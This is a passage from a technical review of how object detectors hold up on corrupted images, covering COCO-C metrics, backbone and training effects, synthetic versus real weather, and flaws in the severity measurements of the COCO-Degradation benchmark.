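On COCO, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scores 36.3 AP on clean images and an average of 18.2 AP over the 75 corrupted sets. Its rPC is 18.2 / 36.3, or about 50 percent, compared with 60 percent on Pascal-C and 33 percent on Cityscapes-C.

Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC but ask researchers to report all three numbers, to help distinguish greater robustness to corruption from higher overall accuracy.

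Both measures give equal weight to every corruption and severity level. YOLO-World averages 29.2, 24.2, 18.7, 13.4 and 9.9 AP at the five levels, so its mPC is 19.1. Its five-level average is 33.1 for fog and 7.2 for zoom blur. Someone choosing a detector for a foggy harbour would learn more from the fog row than from the mean, since nothing suggests that the 15 corruptions are equally common anywhere.

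### Backbones and heads

The backbone of a detector turns the image into features, a grid of numbers that represents what is in each part of the image. It has usually been trained first on another task, such as classifying ImageNet photographs. The head turns the features into boxes, categories and confidence scores. Michaelis and colleagues took already trained detectors from a public collection and compared detectors with the same head but different backbones, and detectors with the same backbone but different heads. The last column of the table is the clean score minus mPC.

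| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | rPC | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% | 18.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 54.2% | 17.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, smaller | 40.1 | 22.3 | 55.5% | 17.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, larger | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% | 17.9 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50.1% | 17.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 50.1% | 18.6 |
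| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% | 20.3 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2% | 20.5 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101, larger | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% | 17.9 |

Two of these detectors score almost the same on clean images but differ on corrupted ones. Faster R-CNN with a large backbone scores 41.3 on clean images and 23.4 on corrupted ones. Cascade Mask R-CNN, which has a small backbone and a more elaborate head that refines its boxes in several stages, scores 41.2 and 20.7. Compared with the plain Faster R-CNN in the top row, the larger backbone adds 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones, while the more elaborate head adds 4.9 and only 2.5.

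Michaelis and colleagues conclude from this pattern that robustness depends mainly on the backbone, because a better head cannot extract more from features that corruption has already degraded. They also found that each corruption, except for the blurs, lowers Faster R-CNN's score by roughly the same number of points whichever backbone it uses.

If two detectors lose the same number of points under corruption, the one with the higher clean score has the higher rPC. Losing 18 points out of 36 leaves half the score, while losing 18 out of 50 leaves nearly two thirds. Hybrid Task Cascade has by far the best rPC in the table, yet it loses about as many points as RetinaNet, which has the lowest clean score. Larger backbones raise accuracy and rPC but do not reduce the number of points lost, so the claim that a stronger backbone makes a detector more robust holds only when robustness is measured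 by rPC. Elaborate heads lose slightly more points than simple ones. The conclusion that backbones matter more than heads holds on either measure.

The cause is hard to identify from Hybrid Task Cascade, because it combines a stronger backbone, an improved head and additional training data. According to MMDetection, its backbone also has deformable convolutions, which are filters that adapt their shape to the image. Adding these to the ResNet-50 backbone of Faster R-CNN raised the detector's clean score from 36.3 to 40.0, its mPC from 18.2 to 22.4 and its rPC to 56.1 percent. With a ResNeXt-101 backbone and deformable convolutions, Faster R-CNN reached an rPC of 61.6 percent. Most of Hybrid Task Cascade's advantage in rPC can therefore be achieved without its head.

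The backbones in this comparison all belong to one family of convolutional networks. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of backbones in open-vocabulary detectors. Like YOLO-World, these detectors read their categories as text, so they have many more parts that could affect robustness. The paper used its own set of degradations, mainly air turbulence, motion blur and pixelation. Detectors with similar backbones kept similar shares of their scores regardless of the rest of the design, with 3 exceptions in 23 cases. Among GLEE detectors tested after the first stage of training, the version with a ResNet backbone kept 54 percent of its score under pixelation, while the two versions with large transformer backbones kept 82 and 88 percent.

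Detectors with similar backbones still differ somewhat in robustness. In the same pixelation test, four versions of the detector GLIP with a small transformer backbone kept between 47 and 56 percent, while versions of MM-Grounding-DINO with the same type of backbone kept around 60 percent. The rest of the design and the training data seem to matter too, but much less than moving from a ResNet to a large transformer.

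Researchers have not settled where in the backbone the damage occurs. Pathak and colleagues plotted the features of clean and heavily pixelated images at several depths of transformer backbones. The two kinds of image formed separate clusters in the early layers and overlapped more in the later ones. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, where fewer features stayed stable under noise or fog as the layers got deeper. The two groups also used different measures as well as different networks. Yang and colleagues divided the change in each feature by the change in the image, while Pathak and colleagues judged overlap on two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances. Despite their opposite findings, both groups recommend working on the early layers.

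### Training on stylised images

Michaelis and colleagues raised mPC without training on any of the 15 corruptions or adding new labels. They used a style-transfer program to repaint each training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A dog's fur may turn into thick brushstrokes, but its outline and position stay the same, so its bounding box remains valid. They trained Faster R-CNN on the original COCO photographs, on the repainted copies, and on both together.

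| Training images | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Stylised only | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| Original and stylised | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |

The detector trained only on stylised images has the highest rPC of the three because it keeps a large share of its low score on clean images. Ranking the detectors by rPC alone would put it first, even though it performs worst of the three on corrupted images.

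On COCO-C, training on both sets raised mPC by 2.2 points but lowered the score on clean images by 1.7. mPC rose from 48.6 to 56.2 on Pascal-C and from 12.2 to 17.2 on Cityscapes-C, while the clean scores fell by only 0.1. The combined set is twice as large as the original, so the detector also trained for more steps. Longer training alone seems unlikely to explain the gains, since it would normally raise the clean scores too, and they did not rise.

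The method also raised Mask R-CNN's mPC for outlines on COCO from 16.9 to 19.0, much like the result for boxes, although one might expect repainting to blur the boundary between an object and its background. Stylising only the ImageNet photographs used to pretrain the backbone had a smaller effect. In an older version of Faster R-CNN, the best such recipe raised mPC on COCO from 15.5 to 16.2.

The proposed mechanism comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which shares several authors with the 2019 benchmark. According to this paper, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects more by surface texture than by shape. For example, they tend to classify a cat-shaped image with elephant skin as an elephant. Noise and blur disturb fine texture first and leave the overall shape readable. Applying painting styles to the training images makes texture useless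 as a clue, so the network has to learn shapes instead. In line with this, training a classifier on both stylised and original ImageNet images made it much better on 13 types of corruption.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested that explanation by increasing reliance on shape in another way. They trained a small classifier on edge maps (line drawings that a program extracts from photographs) together with ordinary images of 20 ImageNet categories. On pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, the classifier trained only on photographs chose the shape 63 times. Training with stylised images raised this to 144, and training with edge maps to 155. But the edge maps gave no consistent improvement on corrupted images, whereas the edge-map classifier should have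 been at least as robust as the stylised one if reliance on shape produced robustness.

Mummadi and colleagues trained their most robust classifier on stylised edge maps with the original photograph laid over them. These images restore the natural texture, and the classifier relied on shape much less. The researchers conclude that stylising improves robustness by adding variety to the training images, and that the greater reliance on shape is a by-product.

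*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) also questions the premise. The researchers removed shape, texture or colour from images one at a time, instead of putting two of them in conflict, and found that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape features. None of this undermines the gain in mPC, which Michaelis and colleagues measured directly. These are studies of classifiers, and none of the researchers repeated the edge-map test on a detector.

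### Do artificial corruptions stand in for real weather?

The main objection to all three tests is that their corruptions are artificial. They can add falling snow to a photo of a summer street, but real snow also covers lane markings and parked cars, changes the light and makes people wear thick coats. A detector could therefore do well on artificial snow and still fail in real snow, or the other way round.

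Michaelis and colleagues knew of the problem and made two checks. The first used Foggy Cityscapes, a set of Cityscapes images with added fog designed to look realistic. The fog comes in three densities, with attenuation coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. The share of light that gets through d metres of fog is e^(−βd), where β is the coefficient, so about 78, 61 or 37 percent of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches the camera.

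With ordinary training, Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4 AP in clear conditions to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as the fog thickened. When trained on both original and stylised images, it fell from 36.3 to 32.2, 29.9 and 26.2. In the densest fog, the detector trained on both scored 7.5 points higher than the ordinary one and kept 72 percent of its AP in clear conditions, compared with 51 percent. The detector trained only on stylised images was almost 8 points worse than the ordinary one in clear conditions, but scored higher in the densest fog, at 22.5.

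This is a large effect, but the fog is also simulated. The result shows that robustness to one set of simulations carries over to a more careful one, but it cannot show whether robustness to either carries over to real foggy roads.

For the second check they used real photographs from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos labelled by weather and time of day. They trained detectors on images from clear weather and tested them on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy conditions. They kept the three sets equal in size because AP tends to fall as a test set grows. In a separate experiment they trained on daytime images and tested at night. They could not test on fog because the validation set contained only 13 foggy images.

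| Training images | Clear | Rainy | Snowy | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.8 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| Stylised only | 20.9 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| Original and stylised | 27.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |

The ordinary detector kept 99 percent of its score in rain, 85 percent in snow and 72 percent at night. Many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads, as Michaelis and colleagues point out, so the rain result is almost no evidence of how the detector would perform in a downpour. Only night, which caused the largest drop, counts as a hard test.

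Stylised training helped in every condition, which Michaelis and colleagues take as a sign that performance on artificial and natural corruptions is connected. The gains on real photographs fit this view but are small. They were 0.4 points in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night, compared with 5.0 on Cityscapes-C. With 725 images per condition, the gains in rain and snow could easily be due to chance. The rainy and snowy photographs also show different streets from the clear ones, so differences in scores between them reflect the difficulty of the scenes as well as the weather.

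This check also compares only three ways of training a single detector. It therefore doesn't show whether the detector that performs best on artificial corruptions would also perform best in bad weather, which someone using COCO-C to choose between detectors needs to know.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues tested many semantic segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. They scored each model on the 15 corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real street images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The correlation between the models' average scores on the artificial corruptions and their scores on ACDC was 0.759. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports a strong correlation between the two.

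Individual corruptions did not all match their namesakes:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The low figure for brightness is less surprising, since that corruption lightens images, whereas night darkens them.

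Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers need not photograph bad weather. A correlation of 0.759 means that the artificial score accounts for about 58 percent of the variation in the real one. Some of this link must come from general quality, because a model that segments clear streets well will tend to do better on any version of them, and the analysis does not remove that effect. The correlation also concerns the order of the models, so it does not show how many points a model will lose in actual fog.

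Yang and colleagues' results give more reason for caution. Their training method keeps the half of a model's early filters whose output changes least when a program alters the image, and replaces the other half with flipped or rearranged copies of the first. They applied it to six segmentation models and tested these on both Cityscapes-C and ACDC.

| Model | Gain on Cityscapes-C | Gain on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
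| Mask2Former | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| PSPNet | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 |
| DeepLabV3+ | +3.0 | +0.1 |

The average gain was about 4 points on artificial corruptions but less than 1 point in real weather. The model that improved most on artificial corruptions got slightly worse in real weather. Yang and colleagues describe the ACDC result as an improvement across most of the models, which is correct, but the gains were small.

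On this evidence, a detector with a much higher mPC than another is probably the better choice for bad weather too, but a training trick that adds a point or two of mPC may not help on a real road. Both of the larger comparisons cover segmentation of street scenes, so it is a guess that COCO-C predicts how detectors handle everyday photographs in poor conditions.

### Newer detectors on the same corruptions

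Detectors have become much more accurate since 2019, and the best ones now also lose less accuracy when images are corrupted. The table below gives an approximate score for DINOv3 on clean images, derived from other figures in its source.

| Detector | Source of the scores | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Michaelis and colleagues | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Yang and colleagues | 37.6 | 17.5 | 47% |
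| YOLOv5s | Yang and colleagues | 39.8 | 19.9 | 50% |
| YOLOv8s | Yang and colleagues | 46.1 | 25.5 | 55% |
| Plain-DETR, DINOv3 | *GramLoop* | about 65.6 | 54.9 | 84% |

The first two rows describe nominally the same detector. In the later test it scores higher on clean images and lower on corrupted ones, which lowers its rPC by more than three percentage points. Different training runs and software versions could easily explain this gap. It is a useful guide to how far to trust comparisons between papers, since it is as large as many of the improvements reported for new methods. For instance, the method of Yang and colleagues raises Faster R-CNN's mPC by 0.7, to the level that Michaelis and colleagues had measured without it. Their gain for YOLOv8s is larger, from 25.5 to 27.0, but its score on clean images falls by 1.1 points.

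Small modern detectors such as YOLOv8s still lose about 20 points, slightly more than Faster R-CNN did in 2019. Training on far more data still leaves some weaknesses. Gao and colleagues tested Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector trained on large collections of images with text, without further training on COCO. It averaged 20.6 AP on corrupted COCO images, compared with 15.9 for Faster R-CNN under the same conditions. (These two figures are not comparable with the mPC values above.) Under pixelation, however, Grounding DINO scored lower than Faster R-CNN, with 5.3 AP against 6.2 on COCO and an AP50 of 10.3 against 26.0 on PASCAL VOC.

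One response is test-time adaptation, which keeps updating a small part of the detector as it processes the unlabelled test images. Gao and colleagues use the detector's own confident predictions as provisional labels, which raised Grounding DINO's average on COCO from 20.6 to 26.0 and its score under pixelation from 5.3 to 23.6. *VLOD-TTA* reaches an average of 26.2 by favouring predictions on which many overlapping boxes agree, and takes about a quarter less time per image. The same method improves YOLO-World less, raising its average at severity 5 from 9.9 to 11.5.

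An adapting detector learns from a stream of unlabeled images with the test corruption, so its score measures how well it recovers after the corruption has set in. This is useful to know, but it does not answer the question that Michaelis and colleagues had in mind, because a detector that encounters a sudden snow shower has had no such images to learn from.

The 84 percent in the last row comes from *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Its detector uses DINOv3, a transformer backbone with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. The backbone stays frozen, so it receives no training on detection, and its features go to a Plain-DETR head trained on COCO. This detector loses about 11 points under corruption, while every detector in the 2019 comparison lost at least 16.

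GramLoop tries to improve on this without training. It sends the features through three of the backbone's 40 blocks twice more. After each extra pass, it compares every patch of the image with all the others and checks how far these similarities have moved from those of the normal pass. Where they have moved a lot, it accepts only a small part of the change. The extra passes raise mPC from 54.901 to 54.986 and nearly double the computing time. The gain is between 0.057 and 0.114 in a resampling test, so it is probably not due to chance, but a gain of less than a tenth of a point has little practical value.

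DINOv3 fits the 2019 conclusion that the backbone matters most, but it does not isolate a cause. Its backbone is very large and was trained on 1.7 billion images, far more than a ResNet trained on ImageNet. The detector also uses images enlarged to 2,048 pixels on the short side, whereas Michaelis and colleagues used 800. Any of these could account for much of the difference. The training images probably also include many that are blurred, foggy or heavily compressed, in which case the test corruptions are no longer "previously unseen".

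The frozen DINOv3 detector is still weak on blur. Chen and colleagues give separate scores for the 17 perturbations in COCO-P, a related set that shares many of them with COCO-C. The detector scores 64.5 in fog and 58.1 under impulse noise, but 47.8 under motion blur, 45.7 under defocus and 44.7 under zoom blur.

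## COCO-Degradation: measuring how strong a corruption is

For each corruption, the software's developers chose five settings, such as blur widths, noise amounts or compression qualities, and numbered them as severity levels 1 to 5. The levels aren't matched across corruptions, so level 3 of a blur may be stronger or weaker than level 3 of fog, yet researchers often treat them as equal. *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, for instance, reports its COCO results for every corruption at severity 3. If a detector loses more performance under one corruption than under another in such a test, it may be more sensitive to that corruption, or the setting may be stronger.

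The same level number can also mean different strengths in different programs. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, compared two operators (programs that apply one type of distortion) that are both called "Gaussian blur". One comes from ImageNet-C, which was built to stress models. The other comes from image quality research, which studies how good pictures look to people and tries to make the steps between levels look equal. On COCO images, level 1 of the ImageNet-C operator softens the picture, while level 1 of the other leaves it unchanged. Becker and colleagues therefore measured every level of every operator on val2017 in a new test called COCO-Degradation.

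### The operators and their groups

COCO-Degradation combines 59 operators from three sources: 19 corruptions from ImageNet-C (15 for testing and four for tuning), 24 distortions from image-quality research, and 16 camera and system faults, such as an obstructed lens or a memory error. Each operator is applied at five levels to all 5,000 images, producing 1,475,000 distorted images. The main detector is YOLOv10-m, with YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR used to check that the trends do not depend on one architecture.

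Becker and colleagues sort the operators by cause and by visible effect. The cause is where the damage arises: the environment, the sensor and lens, the processing that turns sensor readings into an image file, or the transfer of data through the system. The effect is what a viewer sees, such as noise, blur, wrong colours or an obstruction. Fog, for example, has an environmental cause and a weather effect, while JPEG compression has a processing cause and a compression effect. Four causes and eleven effects could form 44 groups, but Becker and colleagues use only 12.

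COCO-Degradation separates the cause of a distortion from its visual effect because distortions that look alike can behave differently. For example, an unfocused lens, a moving camera and smoothing by the camera's software all produce blur. Lens blur varies with an object's distance, motion blur depends on the exposure time, and software smoothing is often uniform across the picture, so a detector that copes with one kind of blur may fail on another.

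The argument is sound, but the 12 groups are not consistent with it. The benchmark puts every blur operator, from defocus to motion blur, in one group and attributes them all to the sensor and lens. Averaging the results by group would therefore hide the distinction that motivated the grouping. The paper's measurements of strength are more useful than its grouping.

### Three measures of strength

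To measure how strong a level of corruption is, Becker and colleagues compare each distorted image with its original using three measures, then average each measure over the images.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the root mean square error, the RMSE of the previous section, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

An RMSE of 25.5 gives a PSNR of 20 dB. Doubling the RMSE lowers PSNR by about 6 dB, so a lower PSNR means a stronger distortion. Identical images have an infinite PSNR, which the tables show as 50 dB.

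SSIM, covered in the previous section, equals 1 when the two images have the same brightness, contrast and pattern. Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, so a higher value means a stronger corruption. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measures how far apart the two images' neural network features are. It is 0 for identical images and increases as the images become more different.

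For the two Gaussian blurs, PSNR and LPIPS give the following readings:

| Level | PSNR, ImageNet-C | PSNR, image-quality version | LPIPS, ImageNet-C | LPIPS, image-quality version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 0.316 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 27.4 | 0.402 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 0.462 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 0.544 | 0.491 |

Level 1 of the ImageNet-C Gaussian blur is about as strong as level 3 of the image-quality version, and level 2 is about as strong as level 4. If a detector scores better at level 2 of the image-quality version than at level 2 of the ImageNet-C version, the difference is not evidence of robustness, because the blur is weaker.

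The paper's software, imdeg, can use such measurements to calibrate a test. It measures an operator on a small set of images, and the user then requests a strength instead of a level. The program picks the closest of the five levels. It cannot go beyond the operator's range, so a request for a stronger blur than level 5 returns level 5. In the benchmark itself, Becker and colleagues keep the original levels so that the results stay comparable with older ones, and report the measured strengths alongside them.

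### Uneven and reversed levels

The steps between levels also vary within ImageNet-C. For Gaussian noise, the value falls by roughly 3 dB per level, from 22.3 dB at level 1 to 10.6 dB at level 5. For JPEG compression, it changes by less than 4 dB over the whole range. For spatter, which imitates drops on the lens, it falls by 14 dB between levels 1 and 2 and by only 2 dB between levels 2 and 3.

Some scales even run backwards in places. The saturation operator has an LPIPS of 0.187 at level 2 and 0.083 at level 3, which is also less than at level 1. The most extreme case is elastic distortion:

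| Elastic distortion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| 1 − SSIM | 0.099 | 0.137 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| LPIPS | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

By all three measures, elastic distortion in this implementation is strongest at severity 2 and weakest at severity 3, so a test that used only severity 3 would apply the mildest version. Becker and colleagues explain that some lower severities move large parts of the picture further than higher ones do.

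That does not necessarily make the lower levels harder for a detector. In the COCO-C scores given earlier, YOLO-World's AP under elastic distortion was 32.2 at level 1 and 15.0 at level 5. All three measures compare the two images position by position, so they can show a large change when a picture has only shifted sideways and is still easy to recognise. The two papers may also have used different versions of the operator, since Michaelis and colleagues adapted the ImageNet-C code when they built the original COCO-C.

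The mismatch between moved objects and unmoved boxes is a second problem. Suppose elastic distortion shifts a 40-pixel-wide dog 5 pixels to the right, and the detector draws a perfect box around the dog in its new position. The predicted box and the old label have an IoU of 35/45, or 0.78. The box fails at four of COCO's ten thresholds, so the AP for this one dog is 0.6 instead of 1. For a dog 200 pixels wide, the same shift gives an IoU of 195/205, or 0.95, and the AP stays at 1.

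This scoring artefact therefore mainly affects small objects. Becker and colleagues warn about it but do not estimate its size, which would require moving the boxes along with the pixels and scoring the detector again. Until someone does this, it is safer to leave elastic distortion out when comparing how well detectors cope with poor image quality.

### Strong distortions that do little harm

Becker and colleagues present the three measures as descriptions of a distortion, not predictions of how much it will reduce a detector's performance. YOLO-World's scores show that the measures can be poor predictors. The table below lists its AP on COCO-C, from *VLOD-TTA*, beside the measured strength of the same corruptions at level 5.

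| Corruption, level 5 | PSNR | LPIPS | YOLO-World AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 11.8 | 0.404 | 31.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.6 | 0.664 | 1.0 |
| Defocus blur | 20.7 | 0.534 | 8.8 |
| JPEG compression | 24.4 | 0.416 | 4.2 |
| Pixelation | 23.5 | 0.340 | 2.8 |

Fog and Gaussian noise have nearly the same PSNR, but the detector keeps most of its accuracy in fog and loses almost all of it under noise. Pixelation changes the pixels far less than fog but lowers accuracy much more. Over all 15 corruptions at level 5, the correlation between PSNR and AP is about −0.4. It would be positive if smaller changes did less harm. With only 15 points, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but it fits what Michaelis and colleagues found for RMSE.

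LPIPS does better on noise, which it scores as much stronger than fog, but it still scores pixelation as the mildest of the five. Calibration can therefore make two versions of the same distortion comparable, as with the Gaussian blurs, but different distortions with equal PSNR or equal LPIPS, such as a blur and a fog, are not necessarily equally difficult for a detector.

### Readings that cannot be right

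Some of the published measurements are wrong or at least inconsistent. The clearest sign is the SSIM column. Where two operators have similar PSNR and LPIPS, their SSIM values should also be in the same region, but they differ by a factor of ten or more:

| Operator and level | Family | PSNR | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, 1 | ImageNet-C | 27.5 | 0.171 | 0.003 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 | image quality | 27.4 | 0.161 | 0.081 |
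| Gaussian blur, 5 | ImageNet-C | 20.8 | 0.544 | 0.032 |
| Gaussian blur, 5 | image quality | 21.3 | 0.491 | 0.393 |
| Impulse noise, 5 | ImageNet-C | 10.4 | 0.662 | 0.069 |
| Faulty pixels, 4 | camera faults | 10.6 | 0.633 | 0.775 |

The ImageNet-C values are lower each time. An SSIM of 0.93 for an image with heavy impulse noise is also implausible in itself. The most likely explanation is that the SSIM calculation used different settings for ImageNet-C than for the other two families. The formula contains constants that depend on the range of pixel values, so a mismatch in that range could lower the result.

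This matters because imdeg can calibrate by SSIM, and the paper's own example does so. The strongest ImageNet-C blur has a published SSIM value of 0.032. The closest image-quality blur by that measure is level 2, at 0.009, which has a PSNR of 35.6 dB and is barely visible. The closest by both PSNR and LPIPS is level 5. Using the published SSIM values to equalise the two blurs would therefore mean comparing a severe blur with almost none.

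The table of image-quality distortions is also faulty because it lists a PSNR of 50 dB at all five levels for five of the 24 operators, as if they did nothing. These are impulse noise, colour shift, quantisation, colour blocks and a distortion that copies small patches to nearby positions. Becker and colleagues note that such entries mean either that the image did not change or that the measure reached its limit.

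Another 2026 paper by the same team, *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, provides a check. It describes a monitor that rates how degraded an image is. The monitor is evaluated by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random distorted image as more degraded than a random clean one. Guessing would score 50 percent. For the five operators that supposedly do nothing, the monitor scores between 80 and 98 percent at level 1 and at least 98 percent at level 5, so in that study they clearly changed the images. For level 1 of the image-quality Gaussian blur, it scores 48 percent, which is close to chance, so the reading of 50 dB is correct there and the operator does nothing.

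Other entries err in the opposite direction, with PSNRs that are too low. JPEG compression in the image-quality family has a PSNR between 0.5 and 5 dB. At 0.5 dB the RMSE is about 241 out of 255, which is close to turning a white picture black, and no JPEG setting does that. JPEG compression in ImageNet-C never falls below 24 dB. The PSNR of linear contrast change is 0.9 dB at levels 1, 2 and 4 but more than 31 dB at levels 3 and 5, yet the monitor cannot distinguish level 1 from a clean image.

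At least seven of the 24 operators thus have unusable severity measurements. The detection scores are unaffected if only the measurement failed, but if an operator itself failed and produced a nearly black image, its scores are wrong too. The tables don't show which happened. The PSNR and LPIPS values for the ImageNet-C corruptions look plausible and mostly agree with each other, so the findings about uneven steps and elastic distortion still hold. Measuring severity is also still worthwhile, but the measurements need to be checked as carefully as the severity levels they are meant to correct.

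### Which kinds of distortion do the most harm

At the same nominal level, ImageNet-C corruptions generally lower YOLOv10-m's AP more than image-quality distortions do. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* reports the same pattern, but this is hardly independent confirmation because it comes from the same team, using the same detector and images. Both papers attribute the difference to design. The ImageNet-C operators are designed to disrupt the cues a model needs, while image-quality distortions are meant to cover the range of visible quality and often leave objects intact.

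Differences in strength could explain much of this result. At level 1, at least four of the image-quality operators leave the image unchanged, and at every level in the table above, the image-quality blurs are weaker than the ImageNet-C blur at the same level. A fair comparison would hold measured strength constant, and neither paper reports such a comparison. The result is a reason to avoid averaging the two families together, but it is not evidence that one kind of distortion is inherently more harmful.

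The 16 camera and system faults behave differently from both. Becker and colleagues report abrupt failures in this family, and the measurements may partly explain why. A broken sensor has a PSNR of about 19 dB at all five levels because the fault has no degrees. Damage to gamma correction, which adjusts the brightness of midtones, measures 14.5 dB at level 1, 29.8 dB at level 2 and 11.5 dB at level 5. The image is close to normal at level 2 and much more damaged at levels 1 and 5, so a five-step scale suits faults like these badly.

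The monitor can also be used to compare the families, and it rates images by a detector's features instead of their pixels. It uses a small network attached to the backbone of YOLOv10-m and trained on pairs of different photographs with the same mix of distortions. The network learned to place such pairs close together and images with different distortions far apart. An image's rating is its distance from the average position of clean images.

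If a higher level always meant a stronger corruption, this distance would grow at every step. It does for 17 of the 24 image-quality distortions but for only 5 of the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. Under Gaussian noise, it tends to shrink as the noise gets stronger. Part of the difference between the two groups comes from the training, which used distortions of the image-quality type. For noise, the monitor already separates level 1 from clean images almost perfectly (99.9 percent), so later changes in distance may mean little. PSNR falls steadily over the same five levels, so the monitor has probably reached its limit and the levels are correctly ordered.

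For the image-quality distortions, the monitor's ratings track the damage to detection quite well. Across the 24 operators and five levels, the rank correlation between its AUROC and YOLOv10-m's relative loss of AP is 0.85. The linear correlation is only 0.41, because AUROC cannot rise above 100 percent while the loss of AP can keep growing. The 120 points are also less informative than 120 independent ones would be, since each operator contributes five and both quantities tend to rise with its level. Still, a measure based on the detector's features looks more promising for judging how hard a distortion is than one based on pixels. Repeating the analysis on ImageNet-C corruptions, which the monitor was not trained on, would be a better test.

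The monitor is meant to warn when a detector may be failing silently, as in the drone footage where no boxes appeared. On COCO images with a mixture of ImageNet-C corruptions, it separates distorted from clean images with an AUROC of 88.6 percent at level 1 and 97.1 percent at level 5. The best of the detectors' own confidence scores reaches 53 and 78 percent. An ordinary classifier trained on the same features and distortions reaches 85 and 90 percent, so much of the monitor's advantage comes from training on distorted images.

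Real weather is harder to recognise than artificial corruptions. The monitor scores 69 percent for heavy snow and 77 percent for dense fog on road images from the dataset Seeing Through Fog, less than for the mildest artificial corruptions on COCO. Adding ImageNet-C's weather effects to its training raises these figures to 72 and 82 percent. Without such training, it could not distinguish light snow from normal conditions in another driving dataset (51 percent). The weather photographs also show different scenes from the clear ones, which makes the task harder than comparing two versions of the same image.

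### The other COCO-C: camera faults

The camera faults in COCO-Degradation come from a separate benchmark, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe on the project site *real worldbenchmark*. They also called their altered COCO images COCO-C, so two unrelated tests now share the name, and a score on one can't be used to infer a score on the other. A companion set, BDD100K-C, applies the same faults to BDD100K's driving images.

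Where ImageNet-C starts from what an image looks like, Liu and colleagues started from what can break in a camera. The site's page *real word corruptions* lists sixteen faults in three groups, each with five severity levels:

| Part of the system | Faults |
|---|---|
| Camera | fog, lens obstruction, damaged focus motor, damaged CCD sensor, damaged CMOS sensor |
| Image signal processor | too little or too much black-level correction; errors in lens shading, white balance, faulty-pixel correction, colour-filter interpolation, gamma and colour-space conversion |
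| Circuit board | errors in synchronisation, memory and the transfer cable |

The image signal processor is the chip that turns raw sensor readings into a normal picture. This processing includes white balance, which keeps a white wall white under a yellow lamp. If white balance fails, the whole picture takes on a tint, but outlines stay sharp. ImageNet-C's saturation operator comes closest to such faults, but it is one of the four corruptions meant for tuning and does not count towards mPC.

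Liu and colleagues tested twelve detectors of three kinds. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify them. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes directly. The third kind uses transformers. Their summary score, described on the site's *systematic evaluation results* page, is a "corruption error" averaged over the five levels and then over COCO and BDD100K. This average can hide the fact that a detector does well on everyday photographs but badly on road scenes, though the site also gives results for each dataset separately.

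All the faults posed a threat to the detectors, especially those that change colours. A high AP on clean images did not guarantee robustness. Two-stage and one-stage detectors were more likely than transformers to miss objects. Existing robustness methods had limited effect against these faults, which suggests that gains on ImageNet-C-style corruptions may not carry over to a damaged camera.

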